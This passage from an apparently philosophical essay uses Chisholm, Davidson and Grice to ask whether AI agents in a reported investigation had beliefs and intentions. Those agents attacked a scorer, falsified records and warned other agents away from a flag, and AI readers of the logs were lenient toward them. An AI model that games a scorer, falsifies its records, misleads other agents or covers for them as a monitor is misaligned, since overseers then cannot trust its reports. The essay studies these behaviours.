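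The inference also resembles Jones's explanation of Dick's silent conduct. The investigators could compare what agents printed with what they did, but as with Dick, the inference depends on the remarks being candid. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately falsified parts of more than 7 per cent of the records, although the falsifications the investigators saw were all small tests that were easy to notice. He also says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. After the experiment with hints, that conclusion is less secure than the one about the scorer, because it relies largely on what the investigators did not find, while the conclusion about the scorer relies on reasons that the agents printed and then acted on.

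The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material and said these readers were often unreliable. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report noted that the readers tended to sympathise with the agents they were reading about. In one case, a reader failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Davidson's principle of charity concerns a speaker's beliefs and doesn't require an interpreter to make the speaker's conduct look innocent.

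Chisholm would have asked whether people could replace these mental descriptions of the agents with physical ones. They can do so for the cash register that "knows" sums, but it is much harder here. "The agents believed that the scorer would read their records" doesn't imply that the scorer would read them, and no list of the commands the agents ran explains the warnings as briefly. By Chisholm's test, then, the agents are a more serious case than the cash register. He could still reply that the descriptions are hard to replace because the system is complicated, and that the agents' words get their aboutness from the people whose language they learned.

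On Grice's account, the messages matter more than the attack. An agent that warned a newcomer had a use for the newcomer's response, whereas a chatbot answering a question about the weather may have no use for the user's. If the agent aimed to make the newcomer believe that looking at the flag was dangerous, the first clause holds. The other clauses require that it also expected the newcomer to recognise this aim and to take the warning seriously for that reason. The records could support this if they showed that agents changed their messages when others suspected a trick.

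Someone who thinks that intentions require a particular kind of inner state would want to test these agents as Lindsey and colleagues tested the rhyming model, by altering the state that seems to represent the scorer and checking whether the agents stop pursuing the attack. The investigators could not even question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
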